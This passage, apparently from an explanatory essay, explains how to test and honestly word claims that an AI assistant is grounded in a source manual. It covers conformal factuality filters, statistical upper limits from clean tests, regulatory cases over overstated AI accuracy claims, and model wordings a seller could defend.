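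All four guarantees apply only to text that has to pass the check. If the assistant quotes the manual correctly and then adds, "So you can wait another month," nothing has checked the added sentence. The seller must either remove such sentences or check them with a less exact method. Exact checks also reject some correct answers. For example, quotation matching rejects an accurate paraphrase.

### Conformal factuality

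If no exact check exists for the property a seller cares about, statistics can still provide a weaker guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapt a technique called conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known chance of failure. The user chooses α, the share of answers that may contain an error. The procedure is:

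1. Collect n sample questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
2. Label each claim as supported or unsupported by a reference, which could be the compressor manual.
3. Score each claim. One of their scores comes from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many support the claim.
4. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would leave only supported claims.
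5. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
6. For every new question, remove the claims that score below this cut-off and merge the rest into an answer.

Suppose one sample answer has supported claims with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and unsupported claims with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Its cut-off is just above 0.7, which removes both unsupported claims but also the supported claim that scored 0.6. With 19 sample answers and α = 10%, step 5 picks the 18th lowest cut-off.

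The proof is short. It assumes that the sample questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The cut-off that the new answer needs is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places among all the cut-offs. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the chosen one, in which case every unsupported claim is removed. In general, if no two cut-offs are equal,

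1 − α ≤ P(every released claim is supported) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit holds for any model and any scoring method. Even random scores would satisfy it, though the filter would then remove far more good claims. The upper limit means that, with many sample answers, the filter fails about as often as α allows. Under a 95% guarantee, about one filtered answer in twenty therefore contains an unsupported claim.

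If α is zero, step 5 requires cut-off number n + 1, but the list has only n. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, set the threshold to infinity in this case, which removes every claim. The same happens for any α below 1/(n + 1). An error rate of one in a million would need at least 999,999 labelled answers. No number is enough for an error rate of zero, because the next unsupported claim might score higher than all the previous ones. Without further knowledge of the scores, an empty answer is therefore the only safe one.

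Conformal factuality can therefore bound the error rate with very few assumptions about the model, but it can guarantee zero errors only if the system never makes a claim.

### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average across inputs. Suppose 90% of technicians' questions concern routine maintenance and 10% concern fault codes. If filtered answers are fully supported 98% of the time for maintenance but only 18% of the time for fault codes, the average is 90%, and the filter meets its target.

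Cherian and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. Mohri and Hashimoto's method was less reliable for people whose pages had few readers. Cherian and colleagues adjusted the threshold to features of the question, which brought the error rate close to the target for both popular and obscure pages. To do so, their method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. (In this experiment, a biography counted as a success if it had at most three false claims.)

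A seller can obtain such guarantees for groups chosen in advance, like maintenance and fault codes. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also gives guarantees for each group, and keeps more true claims by combining scores from several models. But according to *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), exact guarantees for every individual question generally make the output uninformative unless one assumes something about how the data arise.

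The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of sample answers, but a seller usually has only one. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into halves, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of fully supported answers varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers, but a threshold set from so few answers can easily miss its target.

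Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in a product. Technicians may start asking about a new problem, or the seller may replace the model. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues set thresholds using GPT-4's claims and applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of fully factual answers fell below the target, most severely on mathematics problems. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports similar failures for a related method that returns a set of possible answers. With a 70% target, the set contained a correct answer about 70% of the time when the model's settings matched those used to choose the threshold, but only 48% to 55% of the time on average, depending on the model, when the settings differed.

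A change in the conversation can also lower coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage was the intended 90% in the first round but 73.9% in a condition called "unanimous-wrong".

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter on more convincing errors. When they had a model rewrite some of the true claims as plausible false ones, the share of fully factual answers dropped sharply. Adding enough of these false claims to the sample used to set the threshold brought the share back to the target. But the false claims' scores overlapped with those of the true ones, so the new threshold had to be so strict that far more answers ended up empty.

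Finally, the guarantee depends on correct labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims as supported or unsupported. If it misreads a source in the same way both times, the procedure counts an unsupported claim as supported, and the guarantee then covers only support as the model labels it.

### How much text the filter removes

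Mohri and Hashimoto's own results look fairly good. They tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, filtering raised the share of fully factual answers from roughly a quarter to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims.

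Stricter targets remove much more. Rehman and Yeh tested a system that can search several times before it answers. The table gives their results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
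| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

At the 95% target, 11% of the answers that still had any content contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee still held because empty answers count as fully supported, so about 98% of all answers met the standard. A technician who reads "95% guaranteed" would probably expect the figure to apply to the answers that have content.

Across two models and three datasets, the checker kept 11% to 43% of claims at the 95% target, and 17% to 60% of answers had any claims left. Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tests a system with a more fixed search procedure, reports larger losses. In that system, the checker kept 4% to 31% of claims, and 10% to 51% of answers had any left. These experiments used only 60 questions per dataset, 30 of them to set the threshold, so the exact figures are uncertain. With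 30 answers for setting the threshold, any target above 96.8% would have removed every claim.

Better scores let a checker keep more claims. On medical questions with a 90% target, Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of claims using one of Mohri and Hashimoto's scores, and 39% using a combination of four scores trained to keep as much text as possible. They also fixed the amount of text to keep and let the guarantee vary. To keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers, they had to accept guarantees between 50% and 85%. One answer, about the shingles vaccine, lost nearly all its content at 90% but kept almost all of it at 63%.

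If the scores separated supported from unsupported claims perfectly, the conformal procedure would remove only unsupported ones, so the losses come from overlap in the scores and not from the procedure. Using a larger model to score the claims does not reliably reduce these losses, since Chen and colleagues found that larger models often scored claims no better than smaller ones. Small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another did as well or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

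## How should a claim of guaranteed grounding be tested and worded?

A firm that buys the compressor assistant will probably never learn how its checker works or what threshold its filter uses. It will read a brochure claim such as "Every answer is guaranteed to be grounded in your manual." The firm can evaluate such a claim with six questions, taken in order because the later ones have no clear answer until the seller has settled the earlier ones.

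1. What is the evidence set? The seller might mean the whole manual, only the pages that the search step retrieved, or an older edition stored on its server.
2. What counts as support? The strictest standard is a word-for-word match. A looser standard accepts whatever a careful reader would infer, and then someone has to decide the cases on which readers differ.
3. Which inputs does the guarantee cover? It might cover anything a person can type, or only the questions technicians usually ask.
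4. Which outputs count? Some guarantees cover quotations and links but not the paragraph that the model writes around them. If the guarantee is a rate, it could count claims or whole answers.
5. What share of questions gets an answer?
6. Does the guarantee come from construction, a theorem or a test?

If the seller can't answer the first two questions, the guarantee has no definite meaning and can't be tested. The answer to the last question determines what evidence to ask for. A guarantee by construction needs a program that blocks any output without the promised property, so the buyer should ask what the program checks and what it checks it against. A guarantee based on a theorem depends on the theorem's assumptions, and the buyer can check whether they hold for its own use. A test can at most support an upper limit on the failure rate.

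A smart refrigerator shows how much the question about inputs can matter. Its maker advertised that the AI "automatically recognizes" food, so that owners "always know" what they have. Mondaq's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have To Be True* reports that the system recognised 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. The maker dropped the wording after an inquiry by the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator.

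### What a clean test shows

Suppose the seller picks 300 questions at random from those that technicians ask, and reviewers find no unsupported claim in any of the answers. By the repeated-trials formula, a system with an error rate of 1% has only a 4.9% chance of such a clean test. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate p after n clean answers:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

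If 300 answers are tested and none fails, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. A limit of one in a million takes about three million clean answers. A 1% limit means that if the true error rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of such tests would find at least one failure. It does not mean that the error rate is 1%, or that it has a 95% chance of being lower.

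One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. For 300 answers, the limits are 1.6% and 2.1%. A seller who corrects the failed answer and repeats the same 300 questions can't go back to claiming 3/n, because the questions are no longer a fresh sample.

Graders also miss errors. If a grader catches a share c of the answers that contain an unsupported claim, it reports failures at a rate of c × p, and the limit becomes 3/(c × n).

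| Clean answers | Limit if the grader catches every failure | If it catches 80% | If it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.25% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

The 40% column is realistic for a product that already has a checker, because any unsupported claim that reaches the grader has passed the checker first. If the checker's and grader's errors are as correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured, a grader that catches 90% of ordinary failures would catch only about 40% of the ones the checker missed. The seller should therefore measure the grader on failures that got past the checker, or use human graders who read the manual.

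The catch rate is an estimate. The GPT-5 judge for FACTS Grounding caught 68% of the responses that people had rejected, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be 58%. A careful seller would use 58%, which raises the limit for 300 clean answers from 1.5% to 1.7%.

The NAD has raised the same concern about automated testing. Starkey, a hearing aid maker, used an AI tool to test its AI product and advertised the results. According to Legal 500's *NAD's AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026), in September 2026 the NAD accepted that such testing has potential but held that companies must validate it for the specific claims they make.

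A seller can also get an error-free result by running several tests and publishing only the best. A system with a 1% error rate makes no errors on a 300-question test about one time in twenty. If the seller runs 20 such tests, each with fresh questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be error-free. Registering the questions and the number of tests in advance prevents this.

### From the test to daily use

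The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Suppose the seller wrote the 300 questions by wording each of 30 topics in ten ways. If the assistant gets every wording of a topic right whenever it gets one right, the test contains only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 10%. The correct limit may be between 1% and 10%, but a test without failures cannot show how closely results agree across wordings, so the safe choice is to count topics. Similarly, 300 answers with ten claims each are not 3,000 independent claims.

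The limit also applies only to the kinds of questions in the test. If 5% of later questions concern a new compressor that the test left out, the overall limit rises from 1% to nearly 6%, since the assistant might fail on all of those.

Changed inputs can greatly reduce a tool's accuracy. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text, but independent testing on general content found 53%, according to the National Law Review. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that Workado had claimed to have developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when its model had learned to classify only academic writing. The tool classifies text and does not generate it, but a grounding test on one kind of document could mislead buyers in the same way.

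An error rate measured on ordinary questions doesn't apply to hostile users, because they don't pick questions at random. Only a guarantee that holds for every input covers them. A seller can hire people to attack the assistant and report that five testers failed to break it in 40 hours. That helps show how hard the assistant is to break, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how often attacks will succeed, since the next attacker may try a method those five never considered.

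Each update to the model, the search step or the instructions also restarts the count, unless the seller can show that the change does not affect the answers. At 1,000 questions a day, a firm that graded every answer would have about 30,000 after a month, so a product that changes monthly could not support a limit below 1 in 10,000. Reaching one in a million would take more than eight years without an update.

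### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Magesh and colleagues collected the advertising that led them to test legal research tools. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." Casetext wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answers from reliable sources or not at all. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero." The researchers noted in 2024 that none of the three companies had provided clear evidence for these claims.

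The claims also used different definitions of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases and statutes, while another defined it as a plausible response that is completely false. A system could do well by the first definition and badly by the second.

The LexisNexis promise makes sense if "hallucination-free" means only that each link opens a real legal document. A program could enforce that by checking every link against the company's database. But that guarantees very little about the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it correctly cited a real case but attributed the opinion to him instead of the judge who wrote it. They point out that by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations.

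They call that result irrational, which is a fair criticism of the word "hallucination-free." The guarantee itself still has value, since courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. "Every linked citation opens a real document in our database" would have described it without implying anything about the rest of the answer. Even this promise needs checking. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, and one such citation with a link would refute the guarantee.

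LexisNexis later clarified that it was promising hallucination-free links and "not perfection." According to beSpacific's (2026) summary of an article by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, most sellers overclaimed and eventually backed down, at least implicitly.

A 2026 court rule separates the two properties that the advertising conflated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May the Florida Supreme Court began to require filings to include verification that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." A database can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to check whether a filing cites it accurately.

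Critics can also rely on old tests. UNC Law Library writes in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, citing the 2025 journal version of the study by Magesh and colleagues, but the tests took place in spring 2024. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin praises the study but calls it "old and outdated," and harshly criticizes people who still use it against sellers. He is right that it can't show the error rates of current products. It remains good evidence that the advertising of 2023 and 2024 was exaggerated, and its age is not evidence that sellers' newer claims are true.

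### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so they mean little without definitions of "critical" and "severe."

Whether the error rate is per claim or per summary matters as much. If a summary contains 20 claims and errors are independent, one error per 100,000 claims means about one faulty summary in 5,000. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 summaries by testing alone, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. If the grader caught only 80% of severe errors, the number would rise to 375,000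 summaries.

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that Pieces's advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The announcement gave no alternative rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement therefore gives no reliable evidence of how often the product erred.

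Its terms are more useful as a model. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), if Pieces advertises a measurement of its outputs in the next five years, it must disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations. The state will periodically monitor compliance, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024).

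The agreement's one weakness is that it lets pieces make a claim without disclosing the claim's meaning and method if an independent auditor's findings support it. An auditor can confirm that a number is right, but a hospital that doesn't know what the company counts as a severe error still can't judge whether the product is safe enough.

### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

The FTC's final order against Workado applies a general rule that also fits grounding claims. The company may not advertise how effective its detection products are unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. Under this rule, a seller must have evidence for a grounding guarantee before announcing it.

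Advertising claims for a compressor assistant are held to the same standard even though its buyers are businesses. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* reports that many of the FTC's recent cases over exaggerated AI claims concern products sold to other businesses. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) counts 13 such FTC actions. It also explains that competitors can sue under a federal statute, the Lanham Act, and that a competitor who proves an AI claim is literally false does not need a survey to show that it deceived consumers.

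Sellers sometimes defend a bold claim as puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. A Delaware court did not accept this defense for all AI claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, a company that attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product may be liable for fraud. "Guaranteed never to hallucinate" is specific enough to carry a similar risk, although the Delaware case concerned claims made to investors, not claims about an error rate.

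The NAD has asked sellers to disclose the conditions under which a feature works. In December 2025 it reviewed an AI baby monitor that, in the maker's own tests, detected laughter with about 89% accuracy and crying with 78%. The monitor worked only at certain distances and with the baby in view. Mondaq's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny Of AI Advertising Claims* reports that the NAD accepted the description "AI-powered" but recommended clearly disclosing these limits. A seller making a grounding claim would similarly state the edition of the manual, the language of the questions and the share of them that the assistant declines to answer.

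### Jev

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that doesn't write text. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) describes three kinds of output: a choice among options, a score, and the probability that the answer to a question is yes. A developer defines the possible outputs in advance and sends the relevant information with each request.

In the blog post *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), makes two claims about the model. One is that it never makes type errors, meaning its output always has the form the developer specified. He invites sceptics to refute this with a single counterexample. The claim is precise, covers every input, and could easily be true by construction, since software can restrict a model to a fixed set of outputs.

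Almeida also claims that Jev "can't hallucinate," which is true if hallucinating means inventing text. But suppose the compressor seller gives Jev the lubrication page and asks whether the page supports a 250-hour oil change at a clean site. If Jev returns a 97% probability of yes, it has made a claim that the page contradicts, even though the output has the correct form. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes that Jev can misclassify information, be compromised by attacks, or answer the literal wording of a question and miss its meaning.

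TypeSafe's own description implies such errors, because it advertises calibrated probabilities. If a 97% probability is calibrated, about 3 in every 100 answers given with that confidence are wrong. The restriction on Jev's outputs is a better explanation for why it avoids inventing statements than the one Tom's Hardware suggests, which is that it always reports its confidence. A chatbot could attach a confidence figure to every sentence and still make things up.

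Jev could still help the seller. A developer can add "unclear" to the options and discard answers below a chosen confidence level. This reduces errors but leaves more cases without an answer. The developer would have to test how many errors remain.

### Four wordings

The compressor seller could defend each of these statements, given the system or the test results it describes:

1. "Every passage in a quotation box is a word-for-word copy of a complete sentence on the page shown, in edition 4 of your manual. A program removes any passage that does not match. The passage may not answer your question, and the manual itself may contain errors."
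2. "A program copies every maintenance interval from the manual's maintenance table and prints the name of its row. The assistant may choose the wrong row, so check that the name matches your task."
3. "We set our filter using 500 labelled answers so that, on average, at least 95% of responses contain no claim that the manual fails to support. This assumes that your questions resemble our 500. Empty responses count towards the 95%, and in our last test 40% of responses were empty."
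4. "In June 2026 we tested version 3.2 on 3,000 questions picked at random from those technicians had asked. It answered 2,400, and reviewers, who catch about 80% of unsupported claims, found none. We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.16% of its answers to such questions contain one. This result does not cover later versions or deliberate attacks."

The first two are absolute guarantees that hold even for hostile users, because the matching and copying programs run regardless of what anyone types. They can be absolute only because they promise so little. The third comes from a theorem about conformal filters. Its last sentence is important to the buyer because a 5% error rate among all responses could be as high as 8.3% among the 60% with any content. The fourth gives a test result, and its limit is 3 divided by 80% of 2,400.

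The original brochure might have said, "Our assistant is 100% grounded in your manual and never hallucinates." If the product shows quotations followed by a summary that a model writes, an honest version would be:

"The assistant quotes your manual word for word and shows the page. It then adds a summary, which may contain claims the manual does not support. In our latest test, reviewers found such claims in 9 of 600 summaries, and we are 95% confident that the true rate for questions like these is below 3.3%. Read the quoted page before you act."

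The limit is higher than the 1.5% reviewers found because it allows for chance variation in the sample and for reviewers catching only 80% of errors. The new wording is less attractive, but it shows the technician which part of the screen to trust.

### Floor theorems and narrow guarantees

Some critics make the opposite mistake of rejecting every guarantee because "hallucination is mathematically inevitable." Kalai and Vempala's theorem, for example, doesn't refute the quotation guarantee. The theorem concerns what a model generates, while the guarantee covers only the text that remains after a program has compared it with the manual. The model could invent a quotation in half of its drafts and the guarantee would still hold, because none of the invented quotations would match the manual and the program would remove them.

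The same mistake is possible with Jev. A theorem about free text gives no reason to doubt that a program restricted to "yes" and "no" will return one of the two.

Magesh and colleagues avoid this error. They mention the theorem in a footnote, limit it to calibrated models, and base their case against the sellers on the tools' answers. Those answers refuted the broad claims, though the researchers accept that the promise about links could be true in a narrow sense.

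Someone who doubts the quotation guarantee should look for faults in the matching program and its data. If the seller scanned a paper manual and the software read "80 newton metres" as "30 newton metres," a quotation could match the stored text and still differ from the printed page. The program might also ignore punctuation or line breaks in a way that changes the meaning of a table. One confirmed mismatch between a quotation and the page would break the guarantee. If technicians mostly read the summary and skip the quotations, a critic can also fairly object that the guarantee is too narrow to be worth paying for.
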